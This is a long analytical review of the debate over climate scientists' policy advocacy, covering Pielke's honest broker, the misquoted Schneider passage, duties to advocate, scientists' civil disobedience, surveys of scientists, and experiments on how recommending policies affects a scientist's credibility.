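The value judgement in a recommendation can determine which policy looks best. In an invented example, a carbon tax costs 100 million dollars today and prevents 300 million dollars of damage in 60 years. A person who counts future damage at 1 percent less for each year of delay values that benefit at about 165 million today, and so supports the tax. At 3 percent a year, the benefit is worth about 51 million, which is less than the tax costs. A climate scientist can improve the estimate of 300 million, but she cannot use her measurements to determine the right percentage. Edwards raised the same issue when she asked Harrabin, "do we value the people of today over the people of tomorrow?"

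According to the democratic argument, scientists have no special claim to settle questions of value. Chan (2008), writing about conservation biology, argues that society should decide how much weight to give competing values, and that scientists' votes count the same as other citizens'. Lackey allows scientists to advocate if they make clear to everyone that they have stepped out of their scientific role. Even then, he writes, their values are "no more (or less) important" than anyone else's.

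The scientists in the interview study described how easily a researcher can start giving a political opinion without noticing. She presents her results to policymakers and takes care to recommend nothing, though she thinks the results obviously call for some change. When the policymakers do nothing, she concludes that they have not understood and explains again, but they may have understood perfectly well and judged the costs differently. Her calls for "science-based policy" are then a political opinion, although she may still think she is only explaining the facts.

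Goldman (2013) answered Edwards in *Scientists Have a Responsibility to Engage*, published the day the Guardian article appeared. Writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, she argued that climate scientists have the same right as other citizens to express personal views. If scientists' values deserve the same weight as other citizens' values, a rule that keeps only scientists out of policy arguments gives them less than an equal say.

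Surveys can measure whether citizens want scientists to recommend policies, and a large majority in favour would weaken the complaint that scientists were imposing themselves. But surveys cannot show whether the democratic argument is right, because it concerns who ought to decide, and public approval would not make a climate physicist an expert on fairness between generations.

### Policy preferences presented as science

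People are free to reject a recommendation when they can see that it is a recommendation. Pielke considers open advocacy a legitimate part of democratic politics, and worries more about stealth advocates, who promote a policy while claiming only to report facts.

In *The Honest Broker*, Pielke explains the harm by comparing two decisions. People in a room who hear that a tornado may be coming all want to survive, so better information will settle whether they go to the basement. People who disagree about abortion want different things, and no scientific finding will reconcile them. If scientists treat the second kind of dispute like the first, each side finds its own experts and the argument turns to their data. Citizens never debate the values that divide them, and many come to regard science as one more political weapon. Lackey sees a similar problem in ecological disputes and advises scientists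 to press decision-makers to confront conflicts of values instead of arguing over the technical evidence.

Lackey calls the problem normative science, meaning science that researchers develop, present or interpret according to a policy preference they usually do not state. Pielke (2006), in *Normative Science*, recommended an earlier essay by Lackey on the subject and thought it was relevant well beyond fisheries. Lackey's main example is dams that reduce salmon populations in the Pacific Northwest. Scientists can properly estimate what removing a dam would do for the salmon. They cannot say that science requires its removal, because even a catastrophe for the salmon is only one of the consequences that the public has to weigh.

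Lackey's rule also covers single words. A clear-cut forest is worse habitat for spotted owls and better habitat for black-tailed deer, so a scientist who calls it "degraded" is favoring the owls. Lackey objects to "ecosystem health" for the same reason. A malarial swamp and the rice paddy that replaces it could each count as healthy, depending on what a person wants from the land. He also points out that scientists often count only native species when they measure biodiversity, which is a policy choice that readers are unlikely to notice in the resulting number. He recommends neutral words such as "change", "increase" and "decrease", and he counts a loaded word as advocacy even if the scientist did not intend it that way.

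The climatologist Judith Curry has defended a less strict test. In *Refocusing the debate about advocacy*, Curry (2012) endorsed guidelines under which scientists may evaluate policies but not stipulate them. They can report, for example, that one policy has a 95 percent chance of achieving a stated goal and that two others will fail. This is close to the conditional form the IPCC uses. Curry preferred these guidelines to the claim that everyone is an advocate because everyone has values, which she found too vague to guide anyone.

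A scientist who uses neutral words still brings in her values when she decides which changes to measure and report. In a 2013 talk that the climate website Skeptical Science described, NASA climate scientist Gavin Schmidt showed how hard it is to keep neutrality and advocacy apart. He gave the audience a list of statements, including one that global warming should be in the high school science curriculum, and asked people to raise a hand for each one they considered advocacy to avoid. Fewer hands went up as the list went on, though every statement recommended something.

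Critics of advocacy can hide their own preferences too. RealClimate (2024) argues that people who dislike a scientist's recommendation often attack her for making one at all, which spares them from explaining which of her values they reject. This is a fair complaint about some critics, but not about Lackey, who thinks normative science is equally common on the left and the right.

### Standing among colleagues

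Scientists depend on one another for publication, grants and jobs. The professional argument against advocacy is that colleagues who know a researcher is campaigning may doubt her results, even if the work is sound and the public still trusts her. In the interview study's supplement, one interviewee considered a prominent climate scientist "top notch" but thought that people who saw how strongly he believed his message would assume it had shaped his evidence.

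Jane Lubchenco, an ecologist and former president of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, has described the same fear, remarking that scientists dread being called an advocate, a word she spelled with a "scarlet letter A" (quoted in Boykoff and Oonk, 2018, *Evaluating the perils and promises of academic climate advocacy*).

Garrard and colleagues (2016), in *Beyond advocacy*, reply that there is little evidence of such damage among academics, and that the main risk comes from advocacy based on poor evidence. They point to eminent scientist-advocates such as E. O. Wilson, Jane Goodall and Lubchenco herself. Hansen's election to the National Academy of Sciences is a similar case. But these examples leave out any young researchers who spoke out and then failed to get a permanent job.

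Surveys of scientists, rather than the public, can partly test the professional argument. Boykoff and Oonk surveyed 247 American climate researchers in early 2018 and found broad agreement that advocacy should not attract criticism. However, they used a convenience sample, and four in five respondents described themselves as liberal. They also defined advocacy as support for evidence-based climate science, not for a particular policy, which made it easier to approve of. Scientists' stated attitudes may also differ from how they review papers. A better test would give reviewers the same manuscript and tell only half of them that its author campaigns for a carbon tax.

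### What 47 climate scientists feared

Messling and colleagues interviewed 47 people between April and August 2018, 27 based in the United States and 20 in the United Kingdom. Forty-one were natural scientists working on climate, and the other six mainly helped such scientists communicate. The interviews lasted 70 minutes on average. According to the study's supplement, those who agreed to be named included Schmidt and Curry, who disagree publicly about advocacy.

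Some interviewees feared that advocacy would bias science or make it look biased. Others feared that scientists would abuse their authority by speaking as experts on matters outside their field, because lay people cannot easily tell where a scientist's expertise ends. Interviewees also worried about colleagues, in some cases from experience. One said that a senior researcher had publicly accused a group that clearly included the interviewee of seeking fame. Others feared guilt by association if a colleague spoke out. Many of the younger scientists wanted to do more advocacy, but some planned to wait until they had built a reputation.

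Interviewees drew the line between science and advocacy in several ways, and had trouble with each:

- Some avoided the words "should" and "ought", but found that simplifying a result could still make it sound like a recommendation.
- Some kept to their own expertise, though they struggled to say how far it extended into neighbouring fields.
- Some separated the scientist from the citizen. One had marched at climate protests in Washington without mentioning the job, but another pointed out that anyone could look up a speaker's employer online.

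Keeping silent did not always help either. Some interviewees said others had taken their silence as support for the opposing side. One, a climate physicist, would explain what happens when people put a gas into the atmosphere, and accepted that this implied they should not do it, but would not speak as an expert on nuclear power or the right level for a carbon tax. When Harrabin asked Edwards about nuclear power in 2015, she took a similar approach. She said she broadly favoured phasing it out because renewables were the way to go, but added that this was "my own personal view".

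The study shows which worries exist but not how common they are. The researchers chose people they considered relevant, then added others whom those people recommended, so the 47 participants do not represent climate scientists in general. The researchers made no recommendation about which advocacy is acceptable, although two of the three also wrote the reply to Büntgen. They found that scientists on both sides often appealed to the same value. Some opposed advocacy to protect the independence of science, while others thought they had to speak out to defend science from people who misrepresented it.

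## The case for scientists speaking out

Scientists who favour advocacy disagree about how far it should go. Some think a scientist may recommend a policy as long as she says which values lie behind it and keeps them apart from her findings. Others think she has a duty to recommend policies, because she is a citizen with unusually relevant knowledge. The most militant think she should be willing to break the law. Many supporters also think silence has risks, because they believe scientists' habits of caution have made climate change look less dangerous than it is.

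### Schneider on honesty and effectiveness

Critics of climate science often quote Stephen Schneider as evidence that scientists exaggerate on purpose. The quotation comes from an October 1989 interview in Discover magazine, and Schneider later reprinted it in full in APS News, the newsletter of the American Physical Society. He said that scientists are "ethically bound to the scientific method" and must include "all the doubts, the caveats, the ifs, ands, and buts", but that they are also human beings who want to reduce the risk of disastrous climate change. He thought this required broad public support, which takes a great deal of media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios, make simplified, dramatic statements," he said, and "make little mention of any doubts we might have". He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could solve. Each scientist had to decide "what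 the right balance is between being effective and being honest", he said, adding, "I hope that means being both."

Critics who quoted Schneider usually left out his last sentence and the one about the double ethical bind. ClimateSight's *The Schneider Quote* (2009) reproduces the version that spread online, which goes straight from the scary scenarios to the choice between being effective and being honest, and stops there. The blogger first saw it in a YouTube comment and assumed it was made up, then found thousands of copies, all in blogs or newspaper editorials. *Sorry Stephen* (Loder, 2010) reproduces a passage in which The Economist also left out the opening sentence about telling the whole truth and presented the quotation as evidence of an attitude that "militates not just against good policy but against the truth".

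The economist Julian Simon went further in APS News in March 1996, attributing to Schneider a sentence he had never said, "Scientists should consider stretching the truth". Simon told the editor about the error after the issue was in print. Schneider replied that even the corrected quotation misrepresented him, and that he had explained the context to Simon during a television debate months earlier.

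Schneider said he had been complaining about soundbites. He used "being honest" to mean covering all the caveats and "being effective" to mean presenting all the plausible threats. Nobody gets enough airtime for either. He recommended metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, backed by articles and books for readers who want details. He also urged scientists to tell audiences that "what to do" is a value choice, whereas "what can happen" and "what are the odds" are scientific questions.

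The full passage does not recommend lying, but it is less innocent than Schneider's explanation suggests. "We have to" implies that scientists must leave out doubts to get coverage, and a "balance" between honesty and effectiveness implies that a scientist might give up some of one to gain the other. Hansen faced that choice when he refused Broecker's offer to read out a clarification, partly because he feared spoiling the good his testimony had done. Schneider's conduct is better evidence of what he believed. In his House testimony five months before the interview appeared, he stressed how uncertain the greenhouse signal still was, even though he already favoured action.

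### Stating values openly

Gavin Schmidt turned Schneider's advice into a set of rules. Lieberman (2013), in *Gavin Schmidt … Speaking up and Speaking Out*, reports a lecture in which Schmidt told scientists to state their values, not to assume that other people share them, and to examine how their values might affect their assumptions. He also said they should make clear that they speak only for themselves, and that they are free to recommend nothing. Schmidt thought audiences would assign values to a scientist who claimed to have none.

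Gavin Schmidt (2024), in *Science is not value free*, used the same reasoning against Büntgen's demand for disinterested scholars, and asked whether a doctor working on a vaccine should not want it to work. He also thought that hiding one's values was a fragile strategy, because every scientist has values and an opponent who dislikes a result only has to find one to call the work tainted. That charge has less force against a scientist who has been open about her values, because she never claimed to be neutral.

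The vaccine example supports Büntgen's worry as well as Schmidt's reply. Medical researchers may hope a vaccine works, but because hope can affect their judgement, they often run trials in which neither doctors nor patients know who received it. Climate scientists cannot run a blind trial on the Earth, but rivals can repeat their analyses, and Schmidt relies on such checks when he says that science overcomes many individual biases. If scientists are open about their values, rivals know where to look for bias, but the bias remains.

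### Advocacy as a citizen's duty

Schmidt's rules leave a scientist free to stay silent. Nelson and Vucetich (2009), in *On Advocacy by Environmental Scientists*, think she usually should not. They reviewed the arguments on both sides, found most of them seriously deficient, and built their own, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Scientists have a moral obligation to be good citizens.
2. Good citizens have a moral obligation to advocate as well as they can, because advocacy is valuable to society.
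3. Scientists therefore have an obligation to advocate.
4. Their obligation to serve society through science, and any conflict between science and advocacy, override this only on a few occasions.
5. Scientists should therefore advocate.

The second step sets a high standard for citizens. Many people would say that someone who votes, pays taxes and helps her neighbours is a good citizen even if she never argues for a policy, and plenty of valuable activities are optional. Nelson and Vucetich also define advocacy broadly, to include assessing policies as well as promoting them, so Pielke's honest broker, who compares a tax with a subsidy and recommends neither, counts as an advocate. This makes the duty easier to accept but much weaker, since a scientist could fulfil it without ever saying what a government should do.

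The fourth step depends on how much harm advocacy does. Nelson and Vucetich point out that scientific credibility depends on other scientists, because only they can judge whether a sample was large enough or a method sound. They argue that the chemist Linus Pauling lost credibility over vitamin C because he made unwarranted claims for it as a cure-all, not because he advocated something. On public hostility, they appeal to the principle that the prospect of unjustified harm does not generally excuse anyone from doing the right thing. That is a good answer to a scientist who fears insults in the newspaper, but a weaker one to Edwards, who worries that the public will stop believing the science, because the harm would then fall on other people.

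Another argument is that scientists have a duty to speak out when they foresee great harm. Sherwood Rowland, a chemist who warned that chlorofluorocarbons would destroy the ozone layer, campaigned against them before he knew for certain what the loss of ozone would do. He thought the possible consequences were too severe to "sit back and watch". According to Undark, Schmidt often quotes Rowland's question about what use predictions are if scientists then "stand around and wait for them to come true". This argument assumes only that people who see great harm coming should try to prevent it, though it covers fewer cases. It could justify a call to cut emissions but would rarely justify backing one design of carbon tax over another.

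*The activism responsibility of climate scientists and the value of science-based activism*, a reply to Büntgen by Isabelle Anguelovski, Esteve Corbera and colleagues, argues that scientists have both a right and a responsibility to engage in activism, because their knowledge and ethical obligations put them in a good position to change policy. The activism it defends ranges from turning research into material that society can use to taking part in policy or civic events. Civic groups also benefit, it argues, because using scientific evidence makes them more credible and effective. Basing the duty on expertise is riskier than basing it on citizenship, because critics can reply that knowing more about the climate does not make scientists' values count for more.

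Nelson and Vucetich also argue against neutrality. They write that a scientist who abstains from advocacy usually gives implicit support to whichever policy the most powerful people prefer. They compare neutrality about environmental damage to neutrality about child abuse. The comparison works best where nearly everyone agrees that something is wrong and the only question is whether to act. Reasonable people who want lower emissions disagree about nuclear power, and a climate physicist who keeps quiet about it is not obviously helping either side.

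### Reticence and least drama

Some supporters of advocacy think scientists' caution distorts the science before anyone recommends a policy. In *Scientific Reticence and Sea Level Rise*, Hansen (2007) argued that the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica could break up much faster than official projections implied, and that colleagues who shared his concern would not say so in public. In a court case over vehicle emissions, a lawyer had challenged him to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed that the sea was likely to rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing, and he could not immediately do so. Hansen thought that scientists lose more standing by raising a false alarm than by being too cautious, and that the public would suffer from this caution if the ice sheets passed a point of no return.

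In 2007 the IPCC projected a sea level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, a range that left out future rapid changes in ice flow. To illustrate what such changes could add, James Hansen supposed that the ice sheets contributed one centimetre in the decade from 2005 and that this contribution doubled every ten years. Over nine decades the total would be 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 256 = 511 centimetres, or about five metres. Hansen did not claim to know the doubling time, but he argued that such a process looks harmless for decades, so a range that leaves it out seems more reassuring than it should.

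The IPCC has since moved part of the way towards Hansen's view. In 2021 it gave a likely rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 under very high emissions, and said it could not rule out a rise approaching two metres. Hansen was therefore right that the 2007 range was too narrow, but five metres is still far above mainstream projections. The glaciologists might also have stayed silent because they disagreed with him, as some of his critics had in 1989.

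In *Climate Change Prediction* (2013), the historian Keynyn Brysse and her colleagues compared published projections, particularly from the IPCC's reports on physical science, with later research and observations. They found that scientists had underestimated key features of warming more often than they had overestimated them, a tendency they called "erring on the side of least drama". They suggested that it might come from scientific norms, including restraint, dispassion and moderation, which make researchers feel that an undramatic number is more scientific.

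Their evidence is broader than Hansen's, but it comes from selected cases, and a different selection might show a different balance. Hansen's own group made the projection he considered most plausible in 1988, and it showed faster warming than occurred. If scientists do tend to understate risks, that weakens Büntgen's argument, because the restraint meant to protect research from bias would also bias it. But scientists could correct this without recommending policies, by reporting the worst plausible outcomes as carefully as the most likely ones.

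### How much evidence is enough

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make value judgements whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Someone testing whether a drug contains a lethal amount of poison should demand stronger evidence of safety than someone checking a batch of belt buckles for defects.

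Simple arithmetic shows what this means for a public warning. Let *p* be the probability that a danger is real, *M* the harm done by failing to warn of a real danger, and *F* the harm done by a false alarm. Warning does less expected harm than silence when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a false alarm and a missed warning are equally bad, a scientist should warn once the danger is more likely than not. If a missed warning is nine times as bad, she should warn once the probability of danger passes 10 percent. Waiting for 99 percent makes sense only if a false alarm is 99 times as bad as a missed warning. Climate data can help her estimate the probability, but deciding how much worse one mistake is than the other is a value judgement. On this view, Hansen's critics in 1989 were also making a value judgement when they asked for more certainty before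 anyone spoke plainly.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed in 1956 that scientists could avoid judging whether the evidence is strong enough to accept a hypothesis by reporting its probability and leaving the rest to others. Rudner had already answered that a scientist still has to decide whether the evidence is good enough to state that probability. The philosopher Heather Douglas showed that similar choices come up much earlier in research. In studies of dioxin, a toxic chemical, pathologists disagreed about which slides of rat liver showed tumours. Counting the doubtful slides as tumours makes the chemical look more dangerous than leaving them out.

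Douglas argues that values can help a scientist decide how much evidence to demand but cannot themselves count as evidence. A researcher who fears rising seas may reasonably publish a warning on incomplete evidence, but she may not adjust a measurement because the warning matters. Rudner's argument therefore supports advocacy less than advocates sometimes claim. Nelson and Vucetich favour advocacy, but they reject the popular inference that because science involves values, doing science is already a kind of advocacy. They compare it to concluding that bats lay eggs because birds do and both can fly.

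Van Eck, Messling and Hayhoe argued in their own reply to Büntgen that value-free science is unattainable and undesirable. The climate physicist Tim Palmer objected to this claim in a comment on Schmidt's post. He wrote that some climate modellers play down errors in their models, perhaps because they worry that admitting them would weaken the political effect of their results, and that this makes it harder to get funding to fix the errors. Palmer publicly supports cutting emissions, but he presents this as his own value judgement and would rather scientific societies did not make such statements on their members' behalf. Douglas's limit forbids the kind of influence he describes. Unlike Hansen and Brysse, he describes a bias that comes from caring about the political effect of research.

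### Civil disobedience

In *Civil disobedience by scientists helps press for urgent climate action*, Capstick, Thierry and colleagues (2022) go beyond a duty to speak. They argue that scientists may break the law peacefully if something is unjustly undermining people's rights to life and well-being, the action has a chance of working and avoids harm, and it is a last resort. They take the idea of "fidelity to law" from the philosopher John Rawls, by which protesters oppose particular policies and accept the risk of arrest but do not reject the state itself. They think the climate crisis easily meets the last-resort condition, since scientists have raised the alarm for decades and emissions have kept growing.

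They also think scientists can show the public through protest, in a way they cannot in a paper, that they believe their own warnings. People tend to attach special meaning to actions that involve personal sacrifice, such as risking arrest. In their view, an honest broker who calmly presents options to the powerful is not neutral either, but "conveniently unthreatening to the status quo".

The last-resort condition is the weakest part of the argument. If a democracy has heard the evidence and chosen slower action, scientists can still try to persuade people, so they have not run out of options. Capstick and colleagues reply that much of the delay comes from obstruction by powerful institutions, not from a fair public choice. Their argument depends largely on which description is right, and climate science cannot settle that. They declare that all of them have taken part in, and supported,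 groups that carry out civil disobedience over climate.

One such group, Scientist Rebellion, belongs to a movement that *Out of the labs and into the streets* describes as active in more than 30 countries. On 7 April 2022, its members poured fake oil on Shell's London headquarters and pasted scientific papers to the building, and police arrested one scientist. Six days later, members of Scientists for Extinction Rebellion, a related British network, glued their hands to the windows of the government's business department. Finnerty (2026), who was there to film them, reports eight arrests in one part of *Scientists as activists* and nine in another.

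Samuel Finnerty, a psychologist at Lancaster University, had joined the network in 2021 and told members that he was studying it. His ethnography covers four actions between March 2022 and April 2023 and draws on taking part in the group as well as observing it. Most members were not ready to risk arrest when they joined. They typically began with low-risk roles, such as answering passers-by's questions at an "Ask a Scientist" stall, and then worked out how to be both a scientist and a protester. Some went on to riskier actions, motivated by friendship within the group and frustration that research and advice had changed so little, while others stayed in the roles they had or left. In the days before the business department protest, Finnerty sat in the road near Trafalgar Square, which felt daring at first. The next day he joined a bridge blockade, where a police warning felt almost routine.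 He still chose to film at the business department and avoid arrest.

The lab coat caused much of the difficulty. Members wore it so that the public, the press and the police would recognise them as scientists. At first it worked so well that in October 2019 police carried some of them off a road without arresting them. Sociologists and anthropologists felt it misrepresented their work, and some said it had discouraged them from joining. When Finnerty worried that the coat encouraged people to trust natural science too much, a colleague answered that it was "scientism for good". At a march in 2023 he carried a placard about the loss of ancient woodland, and a live-streamer expected him to speak as an expert on the subject, though he wasn't one.

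This is the abuse of authority that many opponents of advocacy fear, and the group knew the risk. Members checked one another's placards, told people their specialisms, and referred questions to colleagues who knew more. For the business department protest, they debated how to convey climate science accurately while still attracting attention, and settled on "New Oil and Gas = Death". Finnerty calls the slogan stark but grounded in evidence. It contains no probability, date or caveat, and it illustrates Schneider's double ethical bind.

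Finnerty's account is good evidence of how scientists come to protest, but it covers one group, and he was on its side. He acknowledges this and checked his notes against media reports and video. He did not measure how the public reacted. *Between Two Worlds* describes an earlier survey of 329 scientists, in which those who saw activism as compatible with being a scientist were more likely to take part. That belief may lead scientists to activism, and Finnerty's observations suggest that protesting also changes how they see their profession.

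### How many scientists agree

The largest survey on the subject suggests that activists are not a tiny fringe. Dablander, Sachisthal, Cologna and colleagues (2024), in *Going Beyond Research*, questioned 9,220 scientists in 115 countries, from every discipline and career stage. More agreed than disagreed that scientists should become more involved in advocacy and protest, and a large majority felt a responsibility as scientists to address climate change. *How scientists can contribute to the social movements essential to protecting climate* gives the shares who had acted and who said they would:

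| | Had done it | Willing to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Climate advocacy | 29% | 58% |
| Legal protest | 23% | 47% |
| Civil disobedience | 10% | 45% |

These shares describe only the people who replied. According to UC San Diego's *Climate Crisis Survey Reveals Scientists’ Willingness to Act*, the researchers sent about 250,000 emails, so fewer than 4 in 100 produced a response. The researchers acknowledge that scientists already involved in climate change may have been more likely to answer. If scientists who had committed civil disobedience were three times as likely to reply as the rest, a true share of about 3.6 percent would appear in the survey as 10 percent. If the same were true of advocates, the 29 percent reported for advocacy would correspond to a true share of about 12 percent. The real ratio is unknown, so the survey is stronger evidence that thousands of scientists favour speaking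 out than it is of their share of the profession.

Comparisons within the survey are somewhat more reliable, though uneven response could distort them too. Climate researchers reported about twice as many civic actions as other scientists, according to *Actions speak louder than words*. This may be because knowing the evidence pushes people to act, or because people who already worry about the climate choose to study it. The University of Amsterdam's *Scientists and climate change extreme concern and high level of engagement* (2024) lists respondents' reasons for holding back, including doubts that the actions work, lack of time, not knowing any groups, and fear of losing credibility.

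## Experiments on scientists who recommend policies

Some scientists who hold back from advocacy say they fear losing credibility. Researchers have tested that fear by surveying people on whether scientists should recommend policies, and large majorities approve. They have also run experiments in which they show people a scientist who recommends a policy and ask what they think of the scientist. Most recommendations did no detectable harm and a few helped, but two somewhat reduced the scientist's credibility.

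### What people want from scientists

Viktoria Cologna and colleagues (2021) surveyed climate researchers as well as citizens of the United States and Germany. Majorities of all three groups supported policy advocacy by climate scientists and expected them to take a larger part in politics. According to van Sebille and colleagues, 74 percent of the Americans and 70 percent of the Germans thought climate scientists should actively advocate specific climate policies. Most of the public apparently wants such advocacy, though many scientists fear the public would punish them for it.

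Cologna's respondents also judged a hypothetical scientist who advocates. Advocacy made the scientist seem less objective, but no less honest or trustworthy, and more likely to act in the interest of society. These judgements are compatible, since a patient may trust a doctor who campaigns against smoking and still not expect her to be impartial about tobacco companies.

Most of the experiments measure credibility with questions adapted from the same scale, on which participants rate how expert, intelligent, competent, trustworthy, honest, sincere, sensitive, concerned about society and caring the scientist seems. None of the questions is about whether the scientist seems impartial, so a credibility score can stay level while perceived objectivity falls. Büntgen and others who want scientists to have no stake in the outcome of their research could therefore accept every result on credibility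 and still object to advocacy.

The largest survey, *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, had 71,922 respondents. In most countries, most people agreed that scientists should engage more in society and policymaking. This is limited evidence of support for advocacy, because scientists can engage in policymaking without recommending policies, for example by answering a parliamentary committee's questions. Cologna's question about specific policies addresses advocacy more directly.

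Even when people are asked about scientists who advocate specific policies, they can imagine a policy they like. A voter who wants more wind farms may picture a scientist calling for them, but might be less pleased by one calling for higher fuel taxes. Experimenters avoid this by choosing the policy themselves.

### Recommendations that cost credibility

John Kotcher spent four years as a communications officer at the US National Academy of Sciences, where he saw how strongly scientific culture discouraged anything that looked like advocacy. He and his colleagues at George Mason University then ran an experiment with more than 1,200 American adults, which they published in 2017. Each participant read a short biography of the fictional Dr Dave Wilson, then a Facebook post in his name. According to IFLScience's *Scientists shouldn't be too scared of the public when discussing climate change*,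 every post referred to a fictional interview with the Associated Press.

Accounts of the experiment differ on Wilson's profession. Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests* (2016) describes him as a meteorologist, a profession the team chose because earlier studies had found that people trust weather forecasters. Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* reports that the biography called him either a climate scientist or the chief meteorologist at a local television station. Messling and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence about climate scientists, but if Pacific Standard is right, some of that evidence concerns a television meteorologist.

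Each participant read one of six posts, in which Wilson did one of the following:

- reported that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere had recently passed 400 parts per million
- described the risks and impacts of climate change
- discussed the pros and cons of two policies for limiting it
- urged action without naming any
- called for limits on carbon dioxide from coal power plants
- called for more nuclear power plants

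Wilson lost credibility only when he called for nuclear plants, and Eos describes that loss as slight. Participants' ratings of the scientific community as a whole hardly changed. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* (2017), the announcement of the study, reports no harm in five of six cases. That count is generous to advocacy because Wilson recommended nothing in the first two posts and, in the third, compared options as Pielke's honest broker would. He made a recommendation in only three posts, and one of them reduced his credibility.

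According to IFLScience, the researchers suggest that people are more likely to object when a scientist endorses a specific position. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the coal post was as specific as the nuclear one. According to Eos, the researchers put more weight on the issue itself. Skeptical Science's *Scientists can be advocates and maintain scientific credibility* concludes that scientists risk their credibility only by backing specific policies that are unpopular. This agrees with Schmidt and Donner's view that the risk depends on whether the audience shares the values behind the advocacy, though a single unpopular policy is weak evidence for a general rule.

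An experiment of this size can also miss small losses. About 200 people read each post, so in a simple comparison between two posts, a true loss of 0.2 standard deviations would be statistically significant only about half the time, and a loss of 0.1 about one time in six. Spillover is even harder to detect. If the advocate lost 0.2 and trust in the field fell by 0.06 as a result, the experiment would detect the fall about one time in eleven. The steady ratings of scientists as a group are therefore good evidence against a large immediate spillover, but not against a small one.

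Beall and colleagues, from the same university, varied the policies more systematically. Dr Wilson appeared again as an expert who had written a newspaper piece about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. For each topic, the piece made no policy proposal, an uncontroversial one or a controversial one, which gave twelve groups of about 200 people each. To check their choice of proposals, the researchers had asked a separate sample of 202 people to rate how controversial the proposals were on a five-point scale.

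The table shows how much each proposal changed Wilson's credibility, in points on an eight-point scale, compared with the text about dangers alone. An asterisk marks a difference that would rarely arise by chance.

| Topic | Uncontroversial proposal | Change in credibility | Controversial proposal | Controversy rating | Change in credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu | Signs about hand washing | +0.22 | Compulsory yearly flu shots | 4.10 | −0.38* |
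| Climate change | Tax rebates for solar panels | +0.29* | A mandatory climate measure | 3.82 | +0.01 |
| Marijuana | Warning labels | −0.05 | Limits on medical marijuana | 3.50 | +0.17 |
| Severe weather | Weather alerts | +0.28* | Limits on coastal development | 3.17 | +0.26* |

Dividing these changes by the standard deviation of 1.42 gives effect sizes. Recommending solar rebates raised Wilson's rating by 0.29 / 1.42, or about 0.20 standard deviations, which is small by Cohen's convention. Recommending compulsory flu shots lowered it by 0.38 / 1.42, or about 0.27. A randomly chosen person from the group that read only about flu would rate him higher than one from the flu-shot group 57 to 58% of the time.

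The credibility scale contained a mistake, which Beall and colleagues noticed only after the experiment. The questionnaire showed eight buttons instead of seven, with the labels 1 to 7 printed in the gaps between them. Every group saw the same scale, so the mistake is unlikely to have created differences between groups, but it may have made individual answers less precise.

Among the four controversial proposals, the more controversial people had rated a proposal in advance, the worse it was for Wilson's credibility. Four items would fall into that exact order by chance one time in 24, so the pattern is suggestive at best. Beall and colleagues did not stress it, and concluded that the topic and the particular proposal mattered more than the level of controversy. The uncontroversial proposals support that conclusion. Solar rebates were the most contested of these, with a rating of 2.43, yet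 they raised Wilson's credibility the most. Disagreement may do little harm until it becomes intense.

The researchers offer another explanation for the flu result. A compulsory injection affects everyone's own body, whereas few people own land on the coast. If that is right, a scientist may risk little by proposing a burden that falls on other people and more by proposing one that everyone will feel, as most households would feel a carbon tax. The climate result is too imprecise to settle the matter. Its margin of error is roughly 0.28 points either way, so the mandatory climate measure could have lowered Wilson's score by about 0.2 standard deviations or raised it by as much.

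An experiment on Nature's 2020 endorsement of Joe Biden for US president suggests that backing a candidate is riskier than backing a policy. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* reports that the endorsement reduced trust in the journal, particularly among Trump's supporters, while Biden's supporters gained little or no extra trust. Trust in the scientific community as a whole also fell, which is direct evidence of a spillover that Kotcher's team did not find. The experiment involved a real journal and a real decision. However, a journal is an institution, not an individual scientist, and an election forces people to take sides in a way that a proposal about power plants may not. Reminding participants of the endorsement had only small and statistically insignificant effects on whether they believed a statement that 97 percent of climate scientists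 agree on human-caused climate change.

### Recommendations that raise credibility

The gains in Beall's experiment are harder for opponents of advocacy to explain than the absence of losses. For climate change and severe weather, Wilson got his worst ratings from readers of the text that only described the dangers. Those readers should have rated him highest if the public valued neutrality for its own sake. Beall and colleagues suggest that people who learn of a risk also want expert guidance on how to deal with it.

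Van Sebille and colleagues found a similar gain in the Netherlands. They started from a real answer on KlimaatHelpdesk, a Dutch website where scientists reply to questions from the public. It addressed whether a green garden is better for the climate than a tiled one. They cut it to 331 words and attributed it to the fictional Professor Ben van Weel of Utrecht University. They added about 100 words for the advocating version, including "So my message to everyone is: get rid of those garden tiles!" Half the readers in each group saw a bar chart with the text and half saw a stock photo. The 996 respondents came from a national survey panel in January 2025.

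Readers rated the professor highly in every version, with averages between 5.1 and 5.3 out of seven. Ratings differed across the four combinations of text and picture (p = 0.036), meaning that chance alone would produce differences that large about 4 times in 100. But no two groups differed reliably after the researchers corrected for the six possible pairwise comparisons, which increase the risk of a chance finding. When they ignored the pictures and compared the roughly 500 people who read each text, the advocate received higher ratings (p = 0.005).

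The second comparison is the better test of advocacy because the picture made no detectable difference and larger groups make the estimate more precise. The advocate's advantage, calculated from the p-value, was about 0.18 standard deviations, close to Wilson's gain from solar rebates. The researchers had predicted no difference, so they were not simply finding what they hoped for.

The advocating text also differed from the neutral one in more than its recommendations. The professor mentioned that he had recently removed all the tiles from his garden and built a wadi, a shallow ditch that holds rainwater. Readers found this text much more personal and informal. The clearest gain was in how sensitive the professor seemed, and a friendly anecdote might produce that effect without any advice. Readers might also have given him credit for following his own advice, and the experiment cannot separate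 these explanations.

Readers who were already concerned about climate change tended to find the professor more credible when he advocated, while those with little concern tended to find him less credible (p = 0.029 for the difference in pattern). An average gain in credibility can therefore hide a loss among the people advocates most want to persuade. Beall and colleagues looked for a similar split between liberals and conservatives, but political ideology did not explain their results. The two findings are compatible, because concern about climate change is much more closely related to how someone will receive a climate recommendation than general ideology is. The split in the Dutch study was small, however, and garden tiles are not a very contentious subject.

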